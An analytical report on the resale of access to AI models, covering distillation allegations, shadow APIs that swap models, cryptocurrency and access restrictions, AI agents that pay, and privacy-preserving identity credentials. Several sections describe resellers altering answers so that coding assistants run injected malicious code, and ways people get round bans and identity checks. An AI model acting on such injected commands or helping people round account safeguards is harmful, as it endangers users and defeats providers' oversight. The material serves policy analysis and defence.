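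Most of Anthropic's evidence remains private. Only Anthropic has complete records of what happened on Claude, so outsiders can't easily check its numbers or attributions. It also competes with the firms it accuses and has pushed for tighter export controls on China, which it argues these campaigns justify. Alibaba had not responded to the September accusation when China Money Network published its summary.

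On 23 April 2026, the White House warned in a memo that Chinese entities were distilling American models on an "industrial scale" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. It promised to work with AI companies on defences and to hold foreign actors accountable. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, describes the memo as a response to a dispute that had been growing in the American AI industry since the start of the year.

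In September, US security agencies alleged that Chinese companies had been distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that the agencies named several routes, including transfer stations, the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, and aggregators that obscure who the user is. Closing every transfer station would therefore leave the other routes open.

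Qian argues that the AI labs using proxy networks to copy models are customers in a much larger market, which exists because ordinary developers want good, cheap tools. Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House both treat the networks as something a few labs designed for copying. If the labs had built the networks, sanctions on a few companies might close them, but networks supported by millions of routine coding requests would survive the labs' departure.

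Seventeen of the servers Team Cymru watched sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading about 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. A coding assistant would produce a similar imbalance, because it resends the relevant files and much of the conversation with every request and may get back only a few changed lines. Team Cymru couldn't read the prompts and didn't claim to have confirmed distillation.

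### Whether customers get the model they paid for

A customer who asks for Claude through a reseller sees only the returned text, so the reseller could send the prompt to a cheaper model and label the answer as Claude's. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, looked for evidence of this.

The researchers started with the published code for papers from two research conferences. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 services used in 187 academic papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, only one service had a valid company registration, and four have since closed.

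The researchers then tested three of the 17 resellers, chosen partly for their popularity. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. In one question, a patient in labour is bleeding heavily and asks to be transferred from a hospital that can't handle a high-risk birth. The official model answered correctly in all three attempts, while all three resellers gave the same wrong answer every time.

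The team tested only three services, and the fall from 83.82% to 37% concerns one model, but other writers have overstated the result. Qian, for example, cites it as part of an audit of 17 services that found widespread model swapping. The team's paper also has evidence against swapping in that case. When the team compared the services' answers to selected questions with those of known models, a method called "fingerprinting", Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model at all three resellers. Something else, such as different settings or extra instructions, may have made the answers worse. The three scores were so similar that the resellers may have shared a supplier, although the test can't confirm this.

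The evidence of swapping is stronger for other models. Zhang and colleagues checked eight models at each of the three resellers. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the fingerprint test and three more matched the right model only loosely. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 looked like GLM-4, a much smaller Chinese model. The method was right 96% of the time in tests with known models, so its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures.

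But in four of the 11 failures, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. A dishonest reseller has no obvious reason to make that substitution, so some mismatches may come from careless routing or errors in the test.

Wu and colleagues ran a newer test on 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. For each model, the team chose 25 questions that the model usually answered correctly but cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the reseller and through the official API.

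Seven of the ten cheap services gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is only suggestive. The worst cheap service got 41% of its Claude questions right, counting refusals as wrong, while the official API got them all right.

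A service can pass the test and still substitute models some of the time. The team simulated this by mixing real answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. The test raised an alarm in only 4% of simulations when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and in 78% when it supplied half. When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of service and model had gained or lost a warning.

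Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 tokens to a reseller that charges half the official price but adds 4,200 tokens to the count. The customer pays for 5,200 tokens at half price, which is 2.6 times the official price of the original 1,000. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the resellers had actually sent the extra tokens, perhaps as hidden instructions, or invented them, but at one service they confirmed from the account balance that customers paid for them.

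These failures harm people who never bought from a reseller. A scientist who tests the safety of "GPT-5" through a shadow API may publish results about a different model. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used disguised harmful requests. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used the resellers would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

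### What a reseller can do with the traffic

Every reseller that forwards readable prompts can also keep them. Chatbot prompts may include medical or legal questions, and prompts to a coding assistant can include a company's source code, its passwords and a record of how its engineers solved a problem.

Such records have commercial value because they can help train other models. Some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit by selling the logs, a claim Qian calls unverified. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but they could have come from people who paid Anthropic directly. Customers cannot check whether a reseller is keeping their prompts, and little would stop a reseller from selling them.

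A reseller can also change the model's answers before the user receives them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that coding assistants run commands on the user's computer, so a reseller could install its own program by altering one command in an answer. Other researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free services and found nine that inserted malicious code. One service took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed.

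Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and setup questions. Their test didn't give the services any passwords to steal or let a coding assistant run the answers, so it would have missed an attacker who was waiting for a better opportunity. Four services returned instructions to use software tools after the team told them not to. The team never ran those instructions, so nothing happened, but a carelessly built assistant might have run them.

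*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the part of the reseller's program that handles prompts and answers inside a hardware enclave, like the one the Open Anonymity Project uses. The customer's encrypted connection would end inside the enclave, so the operator couldn't read or alter the traffic. The customer's software would check which program was running before it sent anything. An honest reseller might install this to earn trust, but one that made its money from logs would have no reason to.

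### Harm to people outside the sale

Some of the worst harm may fall on people who have never used the AI service. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete identity checks for accounts that strangers will use. These recruits are probably paid little. Iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30 in an earlier trade around Worldcoin, a project that uses the scans to prove people are human.

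A person can't replace their face as they would a stolen bank card. Whoever has the images and documents can reuse them to open bank accounts, apply for loans or make deepfakes. If a transfer station's customer then uses the AI account for a crime, the provider's records identify the person in the passport photograph, who may struggle to show they never wrote the prompts. Qian presents these as likely consequences and doesn't say how many victims there are.

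When someone pays for an account with a stolen card, the cardholder has to notice and dispute the charge, and the provider may lose the money after it has already paid to run the model. The suppliers of phone numbers and false registrations also serve spammers and loan fraudsters, so demand for AI accounts may help keep those suppliers in business.

Resale also makes it harder for a provider to respond to misuse. As with unlinkable credits, the provider can still refuse a dangerous request but can't easily tell who sent the next one. If it closes the account, it cuts off everyone who shared it, and the reseller may move its customers, including the dangerous one, to a new account. The reseller may also spread one person's requests over several accounts, which makes the provider less likely to connect them.

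## Whether cryptocurrency lets users evade access restrictions

The claim that cryptocurrency defeats access restrictions depends on three premises:

1. A payment check keeps the excluded user out.
2. Cryptocurrency removes that check.
3. The remaining checks are absent, or the user can pass them.

Cryptocurrency lets a person evade access restrictions if all three premises are true of them. Each premise is true of many people, but all three are rarely true of the same person.

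### The payment check

Payment checks keep some people out. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country, and Anthropic checks a card's billing address and country against its own list. For subscriptions bought on its website, Anthropic takes only credit and debit cards, according to its *Paid plan billing FAQs*. A developer in Tehran whose only card comes from an Iranian bank can't subscribe, even if they hide their location.

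The restrictions also apply to the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which someone in Shanghai isn't allowed to use either. Payment checks can't enforce the restrictions on free users, so the providers need other evidence of where people are. A payment card also doesn't reveal a customer's nationality or a company's owners.

Providers that want Chinese customers can easily accept their payments. Citing users' accounts, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in November 2026 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had begun accepting UnionPay cards and Alipay, and that its subscription page offered mainland China as a region (*马斯克xAI Grok据称已支持中国银联和支付宝付款*). If those accounts are right, the main obstacle between a user in Shanghai and an American model is the provider's decision not to serve that user. The payment card is only one of the signals a provider uses to enforce that decision.

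### Whether leading providers take cryptocurrency

OpenAI and Anthropic don't list cryptocurrency among the payment methods they accept, though OpenAI's *Multi‑currency billing* includes several local payment systems. Customers who subscribe through a phone app pay Apple or Google, which set their own payment options.

Google has come closest to taking cryptocurrency directly. Its cloud division, which sells access to Google's Gemini models, had accepted PayPal's stablecoin from two customers by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Google sent both customers normal invoices, which they paid with the stablecoin. Google knew who they were, so paying this way did not make them anonymous.

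Anyone else who has only cryptocurrency must convert it into something the provider accepts or find a reseller. One way to convert it is to load it onto a crypto-funded card, which the provider checks like any other card. A card from a supported country may pass even if the holder is elsewhere. China Money Network notes that such cards make it hard for a business to know who its customers are and where they live, though some card companies cap payments to certain merchants.

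Providers can close this route by refusing prepaid cards, without any rule about cryptocurrency. OpenAI already refuses them for API credits. DigitalOcean, which rents out servers, accepts stablecoins from some customers but refuses virtual and prepaid cards from everyone.

A reseller gets around the payment check by paying the provider with its own card. The provider sees the same payment whether the customer paid the reseller in bitcoin, yuan or banknotes. In that case, the second premise wrongly attributes the reseller's role to cryptocurrency.

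### The checks that remain

Of the barriers that Qian lists for users in China (location blocks, phone numbers, cards and selfies), cryptocurrency can replace only the card.

People do get past the other barriers. Team Cymru found tens of thousands of relay servers, and Qian wrote that she could still reach Claude from mainland China through a VPN without facing an identity check. She also points out that Singapore led the world in use of Claude per person in April 2026, and implies that some of those users were in China. That is weak evidence by itself, since Singapore is rich and has many international companies' regional offices. Stripe, which processes payments for many AI businesses, describes fraudsters who open millions of fake accounts to use up free sign-up credits, and who can pass the sign-up checks without paying anything.

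The third premise is therefore often true, but in those cases cryptocurrency usually adds little. Paying with bitcoin doesn't get a user past the location, phone and selfie checks, and people who can pass them have often found a way to pay as well, because the same underground suppliers sell cards, phone numbers and ready-made accounts.

Cryptocurrency helps only people who can pass every check except the one on payment. Some of the clearest examples are people who aren't evading any restriction. The developer in India whose two Visa cards didn't work with OpenAI was in a supported country and lacked only a way to pay.

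### Five customers

Cryptocurrency is necessary for a customer who couldn't get access without it, and sufficient for one who needs nothing else to get access. It can also help without being necessary or sufficient, by making access cheaper, easier or more private. The table applies the four questions about anonymity to five customers.

| Customer | Who paid? | Where did the request come from? | Who is using the service? | Are they allowed to? | Cryptocurrency is |
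|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eligible person who wants privacy | The provider doesn't know, if they use a bitcoin gateway | Their own address, the gateway's or a relay's | Prompts or a login may reveal it | Yes | Helpful for privacy, irrelevant to permission |
| A student in Shanghai | The reseller | The reseller's server | The provider sees only the reseller | No | Usually irrelevant |
| A firm distilling a model | Resellers, or many separate cards | Many servers | Patterns across accounts may reveal the firm | No | Helpful |
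| A person banned for dangerous requests | A payer with no link to the old account | Depends on their connection | A phone number, ID or device may match the old account | No | Slightly helpful |
| An AI agent with its own wallet | A wallet address | The data centre where the agent runs | Whoever gave the agent its task | Depends on that person or company | Necessary at some small sellers, irrelevant at OpenAI and Anthropic |

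For someone who is already allowed to use a model, paying with cryptocurrency affects privacy but not access. Suppose a nurse in Ohio wants to ask a model about her own depression. If she pays a bitcoin gateway, the model's provider doesn't get her name or card number with the question. She could also avoid using her card by buying an OpenAI gift card with cash, though she would still need an account. Unlinkable credits would protect her privacy better than either, even if she bought them with a card in her own name.

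The student in Shanghai can pay a transfer station through WeChat or Alipay. Paying with stablecoins would be harder because mainland China prohibits virtual asset businesses, so the student would first have to find a willing seller.

The student may not need an American model. *Your Free AI Tokens Come With a Mystery Tab* (McCallef, 2026) cites reporting by the news site Rest of World that Chinese banks, phone companies and cafés give customers credits for Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax models. The largest offers reach 3 billion tokens, enough for a million exchanges of 3,000 tokens each. In July, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, joined the Agricultural Bank of China and American Express to launch a credit card that rewards spending with tokens.

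A student in Moscow has fewer ways to pay, because Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad in 2022 and few Russians have a Chinese payment account. A stablecoin may be the easiest way for this student to pay a foreign reseller, and could even be the only one. But cryptocurrency alone isn't enough, because the student also needs a reseller with a working account.

A provider that has banned someone for dangerous requests already has a record of that person. Paying in cryptocurrency would avoid a match with the old card, but so would any payment method the provider hasn't seen before. The provider could still recognize the person by their old phone number or passport.

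If a banned person returns through a reseller, the provider may never learn of it, whatever payment method the person uses. Qian warns that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could plausibly use the same methods as a developer whom Anthropic blocks for living in China.

### When the customer is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, and some agents can now spend money. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) argues that cards and bank accounts don't suit agents, because agents have no government ID and may make many payments too small to justify a card fee. Lightning Labs makes Lightning software, so it has an interest in this argument. Its tools let an agent pay through L402 without an account or API key. The developer can cap both the price of a single request and the agent's total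 spending.

Agents can also operate without a wallet. A developer can give an agent an API key and turn on Anthropic's auto-reload, which charges the developer's card for more credits whenever the balance falls below a chosen level. The agent could then run for months without handling a payment. It needs cryptocurrency only to buy from sellers that accept no other form of payment.

Sellers of this kind do noticeable business. Forkast reports that the x402 payment protocol had carried 169 million transactions on Coinbase's Base network by July 2026, with payments running at $600 million a year. These figures don't show how much was spent on AI models, because sellers can also use x402 to charge for data, web pages and software tools.

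The large companies building such systems have mostly tied each agent to a known customer. Amazon's cloud division lets agents pay in stablecoins from a Coinbase or Stripe wallet, within limits the developer sets. According to AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026), the developer can see every transaction in the service's logs. Cloudflare is testing a similar system for sellers. Grigera Naón's *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (2026) reports that the system opened in September as a closed trial for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States.

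A seller that asks only for payment can't restrict access by country or owner. Suppose a company in Beijing and another in Seattle each run an agent on a server in Oregon. Both agents have American network addresses, and neither wallet shows its owner's country. To tell them apart, the seller would have to ask who operates each agent, and these payment systems let sellers skip that step. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't skipped it, since an agent that uses their APIs still needs a key from somebody's account.

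### What it costs to copy a model

Anthropic accused Alibaba of 151 million exchanges through 5,000 accounts, and their cost depends mainly on how long the prompts and answers were. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If those prices applied to all the exchanges, then

cost in dollars = exchanges × (5 × input tokens + 25 × output tokens) / 1,000,000

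where the token counts are averages for one exchange. A different model would change the total in proportion to its prices.

| Assumed length of an exchange | Cost of one | Cost of 151 million |
|---|---|---|
| Short: 500 tokens in, 500 out | 1.5 cents | $2.3 million |
| Medium: 1,000 in, 2,000 out | 5.5 cents | $8.3 million |
| Long, as in coding work: 20,000 in, 2,000 out | 15 cents | $23 million |

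The medium estimate falls to between $0.8 million and $2.5 million at the discounts of 70% to 90% that transfer stations usually offer. If all 5,000 accounts had Anthropic's $200 monthly plan, they would have cost $1 million a month. Under the medium assumption, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost about $8,000.

Alibaba's revenue is over $100 billion a year, so it could afford any of these sums. Opening thousands of accounts and keeping them running is harder than paying for them. Separate crypto-funded cards might hide a shared payment method, one of the signs that led Anthropic to connect DeepSeek's accounts, but they wouldn't hide the other signs.

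If a firm paid a reseller $8.3 million in stablecoins, anyone could see the transfer on the public ledger, but its size alone wouldn't attract much attention. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) cites Chainalysis data on transfers between users in mainland China, and $8.3 million is less than 0.01% of the $104 billion total.

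The payment would be much easier to notice once an investigator had identified the reseller's address. They could do this by buying a few dollars of access and watching where the money went, as Meiklejohn and colleagues did with bitcoin businesses in 2013. Most of the reseller's other customers might spend $20 at a time, so a customer who had spent millions would be obvious.

Splitting the money would help less than it seems. Divided among 5,000 accounts, $8.3 million comes to an unremarkable $1,660 or so each, but every new wallet has to be funded, and if one address funds them all, that is also visible on the ledger. 方 reports that, according to Chainalysis, which sells tracing software, investigators can use the ledger to connect resellers, users and payment processors even when payments pass through several layers.

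A Chinese firm could keep the payment off public ledgers by sending yuan from its bank to a Chinese reseller. The bank and the Chinese authorities could see that transfer, but American investigators ordinarily couldn't. A firm worried mainly about American scrutiny therefore has good reason not to use cryptocurrency for this payment.

### What cryptocurrency does for resellers

The best argument that cryptocurrency undermines access restrictions is that it helps the people who supply access pay for what they need. A transfer station in Guangzhou collects yuan from its customers, but it has to pay for foreign accounts, phone numbers and servers, and China limits each person's purchases of foreign currency to $50,000 a year. With stablecoins, the operator can pay an account merchant in Jakarta within minutes, even if the two have never met and share no bank or payment app. The operator can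 also pay the AI provider using cards loaded with stablecoins.

Cryptocurrency also suits the sale of goods that may soon stop working. A seller with too many disputed charges can lose the ability to take cards, whereas bitcoin has no chargebacks and no bank that can object to what the seller does. This helps the seller stay in business but moves the risk to the buyer, who has little hope of a refund.

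If resellers pay their suppliers in cryptocurrency, the student in Shanghai who pays through Alipay may depend on it without using it themselves. Chainalysis found that 40 of 100 resellers accepted cryptocurrency, but its survey covered only how customers pay. It would therefore miss any payments to suppliers, which could be a large part of cryptocurrency's role.

Cryptocurrency can move large sums past official barriers in other kinds of trade. According to Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026), the volume of sanctions evasion by states such as Russia and Iran rose by 694% in 2025. People in China still send each other stablecoins despite the country's ban, and International Business Times reports that this leaves American and European companies to check for themselves who owns a wallet and where its money came from. Neither finding is about AI, though, and a government buying weapons or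 selling oil can put far more effort into arranging payment than a small reseller can.

The argument is convincing that cryptocurrency makes the trade cheaper and more convenient, but less convincing that the trade depends on it. Resellers can also work with partners abroad who have ordinary bank accounts, or use informal money changers. Losing cryptocurrency would make their business slower and more expensive, but they have room to raise prices. A transfer station that charged 2 yuan instead of 1 for a dollar's worth of Claude would still be more than 70% cheaper than Anthropic.

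Cryptocurrency's importance also depends on whether governments restrict other payment methods. If the Chinese government ordered WeChat and Alipay to cut off transfer stations, stablecoins would be an obvious replacement, and the student in Shanghai would be in much the same position as the one in Moscow.

### Open-weight models and rented computing

People whom OpenAI and Anthropic exclude can run an open-weight model on their own computers without using cryptocurrency. After the download, they make no payments, send no requests over the internet and have no account for anyone to close, so all four questions about anonymity no longer matter.

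Users who switch to open-weight models give up some ability. In December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. The student in Shanghai would hardly notice the difference in a translation, but might notice it in a difficult programming project. An open-weight model is less useful to a firm that wants to copy the newest abilities, since the firm would be copying a model that its competitors have already surpassed.

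Open-weight models probably matter more than any payment method to someone banned over dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it to refuse less, and no provider monitors their requests. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed models, account bans and identity checks can delay access to a dangerous ability only briefly, unless developers stop releasing open-weight models that have it.

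Computer memory puts the best of these models out of most people's reach. The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly

billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 15 GB of memory and can run on a good gaming computer. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB. An H100 chip has 80 GB, so the larger model needs at least seven, and in practice a server with eight. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the server costs $20 an hour.

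Users who rent a server have to pay for it, which again raises the question of whether they can stay anonymous. DigitalOcean accepts stablecoins from some customers, using more than 400 kinds of wallet, but asks them for a name and address. It also takes UnionPay and Alipay, so many Chinese customers wouldn't need cryptocurrency to pay.

However they pay, customers gain some privacy by renting a server instead of buying answers from an AI company. They choose the software and decide whether it keeps a record of the prompts. The rental company knows who has the server and when they use it, but doesn't routinely receive the text.

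US export rules do not restrict rentals as small as eight H100s. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses the November rule, which is meant to restrict China's use of advanced computing from abroad. Eight H100s provide only about 1% of the computing power at which that rule begins to apply. A firm training a leading model would need far more chips, and paying in cryptocurrency would not bring it below the threshold.

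Cryptocurrency makes more difference in decentralised computing markets, where many separate owners rent out their chips. Some of these markets let customers pay from a wallet without giving a name, and may accept only cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency may be necessary for someone who needs a large open-weight model and can't identify themselves to an ordinary rental company.

These customers use a stranger's machine, whose owner may be able to copy their prompts from its memory, and their payments usually appear on a public ledger. The largest models are also hard to run on chips scattered among different owners, because the chips must constantly exchange data and home internet connections are too slow. An AI agent with a wallet could use the same markets, and Lightning Labs expects agents to buy computing, among other things.

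## Whether eligibility can be proved without giving up anonymity

A bitcoin payment doesn't show a provider whether the customer may use its model, while a passport does but also reveals the customer's name, birthday and face. Cryptographers have designed credentials that could let a customer prove that they are over 18, or a citizen of a permitted country, without revealing anything else. How much of an identity check such a credential could replace depends on why the provider requires the check.

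### The case for checking identity

A ban works only if the banned person can't return immediately. A new email address and phone number are cheap, but a new passport with a matching face is much harder to get. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022.

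Identity checks can also show who misused a model. The advisory firm Forrester predicts in its note *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that Anthropic's checks will deter hackers and make it easier to trace activity to users, but it offers no measurements. Tracing matters for safety, according to Qian, because AI developers count account suspension among their safeguards, and suspension works only if they can attribute behaviour to a person and losing an account cuts that person off.

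The law gives providers another reason to check customers' identities. A company that had already seen every customer's passport could have obeyed the nationality order of June 2026 without blocking everyone. It could also compare customers' names with the sanctions list.

Qian mainly objects that every check has created a trade in getting around it. Customers buy VPNs to get around location blocks, foreign numbers to pass phone checks, and other people's faces to pass selfie checks. A user who moves to a reseller also becomes harder to watch or ban. Forrester expects other customers to leave for providers that don't check, or for models they run themselves.

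Qian accepts that blocking raises the cost, and supporters of checks can argue that a higher cost still deters people. How much it deters them depends on what an account is worth. Suppose a borrowed face costs $30, about the most that iris scans fetched in the Worldcoin trade. Qian reports that some resellers open accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit, and they would lose $25 on each account. A reseller that splits a $200 monthly plan among several customers would pay 15% more in the first month and nothing extra after that. Faces for 20,000 accounts, the size of the network Anthropic described in February, would cost $600,000, which a large company copying a model could easily afford.

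At that price, checks would end the farming of free credits, but much of the resale trade would continue. Transfer stations were still selling Claude cheaply after Anthropic began its checks, although the company was checking only some users.

### The case for anonymous access

People ask chatbots about things they haven't told anyone, such as a symptom or a plan to leave a marriage. An identity check attaches a verified name to the record of those chats. A provider can keep identity documents separate from prompts, as Anthropic does by leaving them with Persona, but the account still links the two, and a court can demand both. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against it.

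Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers who had attacked one of its contractors might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. One company may hold documents from customers of many websites. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a finding that a single company serves over 60% of the sites that check ages in the US states that require it. That company often collects a face photo, an ID document and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

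A company can reduce the risk most by deleting documents as soon as it has checked them. But then it can't use them to trace an abuser six months later, and tracing abusers is one of the main reasons for collecting them.

Adler and colleagues quote a figure of about 850 million people worldwide without official identification, and note that refugees may struggle to obtain or keep it. Many of these people probably lack reliable internet access too, so an AI provider's ID check would exclude fewer people than the figure suggests. Anthropic also rejects some forms of ID, such as digital driving licences.

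Identity checks may also make people censor themselves. Adler and colleagues warn that people may do this if they merely believe that someone can connect their words to their name. Some evidence for this comes from outside AI. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013.

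Using a chatbot differs from reading an encyclopaedia, and most paying customers have already given their provider a bank card. Identity checks would probably most affect the behaviour of people who use free accounts under invented names.

### How a customer could prove one fact

Anthropic already accepts proof of a single fact, that a user is at least 18. Claude is only for adults, and when the company suspects that a user is younger, it offers them a check by an outside firm, Yoti. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the user can take a selfie for an age estimate, photograph an ID document, or share an "over 18" confirmation from Yoti's app. Yoti deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

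The user has to trust Yoti with the images, and the result goes to an account that Anthropic can already recognise. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) contrasts trusted notaries, which vouch for a fact, with zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on cryptography instead. Suppose a woman in Lyon wants to use a zero-knowledge proof to show an AI provider that she is over 18:

1. Her phone creates a secret number and keeps it.
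2. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks her identity in the ordinary way. It signs a credential containing her date of birth, her nationality, an expiry date and a disguised form of the secret.
3. On 5 December 2026, the provider asks for proof that she was born on or before 5 December 2008.
4. Her phone sends a proof that it holds a genuine, unexpired credential with such a date. The provider learns neither the date nor which credential it is.
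5. Her phone also sends a pseudonym and proves that it calculated the pseudonym from the secret in her credential.

The pseudonym is a hash of two things:

pseudonym = H(secret, provider's name)

She gets the same pseudonym whenever she signs up with this provider, so she can't pose as two customers. She gets a different one with another provider, and the two providers can't link the pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help. The pseudonym works like the nullifier in unlinkable payment credits, except that it changes with each provider rather than each payment.

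Cancelling a credential is harder than issuing one. If the woman loses her phone, the issuer must know which credential was hers to cancel it, but it may have kept no record of that in order to protect her privacy. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly. If the issuer replaces lost credentials too readily, a person could falsely report a loss and end up with two.

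An issuer that knows which credential to cancel can add it to a block list. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes a proof that a hidden identity is on a list of valid identities and not on the block list. The provider learns that the identity meets both conditions but not which identity it is.

Porcelli's design instead relies on expiry. The issuer hands out blind-signed tokens and changes its signing key at the end of each period, which invalidates the old tokens. If a key lasts a month and someone steals a phone on the third day, the thief could use the tokens on it for almost four weeks.

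### Systems available in December 2026

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, proposed personhood credentials to help websites tell people from AI systems. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder uses it under a different pseudonym at each service. The issuer might check a tax number, scan a body part or rely on people who vouch for one another. World, formerly Worldcoin, says its iris scans have verified about 18 million people. A personhood credential limits how many accounts a person can open, but doesn't by itself show the person's age or country.

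A passport can supply those facts without the holder having to request a new credential. Modern passports contain a chip with the holder's details and the issuing government's digital signature. *zk-X509* (2026) describes zkPassport, which reads the chip with a phone's contactless reader and generates zero-knowledge proofs from the data.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes a similar proposal from Google as highly complex and based on very recent cryptography that other experts had not yet verified. Passport proofs also don't show whether a government has cancelled the passport, because the data on the chip stays the same, so the provider needs some other way to find out.

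Under a much larger European Union project, every member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is an app that holds a state-issued identity and other documents. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 countries had delivered one. In early December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on certification requirements.

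The wallet can share one fact instead of a whole document, but that doesn't make its owner anonymous. Porcelli explains that websites can recognise a reused credential, much as they could a serial number. Issuing many single-use copies prevents this, but an issuer that cooperates with a website can still identify the owner.

Zero-knowledge proofs would close both gaps. The EU has published specifications for them, and Porcelli reports that a phone can produce a proof in under a second. But the EU's reference app, which countries can use as a model, doesn't enable them.

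A separate EU system for age checks uses batches of single-use confirmations. It has the same weakness, because the issuing company has seen each confirmation and could recognise it later.

| System | What a customer can prove | Who could still trace the customer through it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoti's check for Claude | Being over 18 | Anthropic, through the account | In use |
| EU age confirmations | Being over a set age | The issuer, if a website helps | Specification published; Commission urges launch by the end of 2026 |
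| EU wallet without zero-knowledge proofs | Facts in its documents | The issuer, if a website helps | Late in most countries |
| EU wallet with zero-knowledge proofs | The same facts | Nobody | Specified, but off in the reference app |
| Passport proofs | Age or citizenship | Nobody | Early products |
| Personhood credentials | Being one distinct person | Nobody, if the issuer follows the proposal | Mostly a proposal |

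The second-to-last column covers only the credential. A network address or a revealing prompt can still identify someone even if their proof is perfect.

Critics doubt that the wallets will be as private as the EU intends. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Germany plans to offer its wallet from January 2027. In *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) of the digital rights group epicenter.works told the German parliament that the bill behind it lacked essential safeguards and that the wallet might not be trusted enough to recommend.

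Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026) reports that experts also warned parliament about "over-identification". A website that would never have asked for a passport might ask users to identify themselves with a digital wallet because they can do so with one tap. Convenient credentials could therefore reduce what each check reveals but make checks much more common.

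### Nationality, location and ownership

The June 2026 order is close to an ideal case for a passport proof. Anthropic could have asked each user to prove American citizenship without learning their names, and kept serving those who did. Americans without a passport would have needed another credential, and Anthropic's business customers would have had to pass the request on to their own users.

A passport proof would work less well if the government had excluded the citizens of one country. The proof shows that someone holds an allowed citizenship but does not rule out a second one, so a citizen of the excluded country who also had an allowed passport could use that one.

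Officials might also want to know who the users were, not just whether they were eligible. US export rules require companies to keep records of their exports for five years, and Anthropic's records would have contained valid proofs but no names. If the government later learned that a foreign intelligence service had used borrowed passports, Anthropic could not have identified the accounts involved.

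Anonymous proof is less suited to sanctions law because the sanctions list consists largely of names. A phone could in principle prove that its owner's name isn't on the list. But one person may appear under several aliases and spellings, and companies look for near matches, which a simple proof of absence would miss. A provider that relied on the proof would still face strict liability if it served someone on the list.

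Most company restrictions depend on the user's location, which no identity document can establish. The Russian in New Zealand who lost his Claude account after showing his passport would have been better off with a credential proving that he lived there. But even that credential wouldn't have shown whether he was in Auckland or visiting Moscow when he sent a prompt, so the provider would still need his network address or other evidence.

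Proving compliance with Anthropic's 50% ownership rule requires a different kind of credential, because the rule depends on who owns a company. EU law provides for wallets that identify companies, but the identifying data doesn't include a full list of indirect owners. An auditor would have to trace those owners and sign a statement that the company meets the rule.

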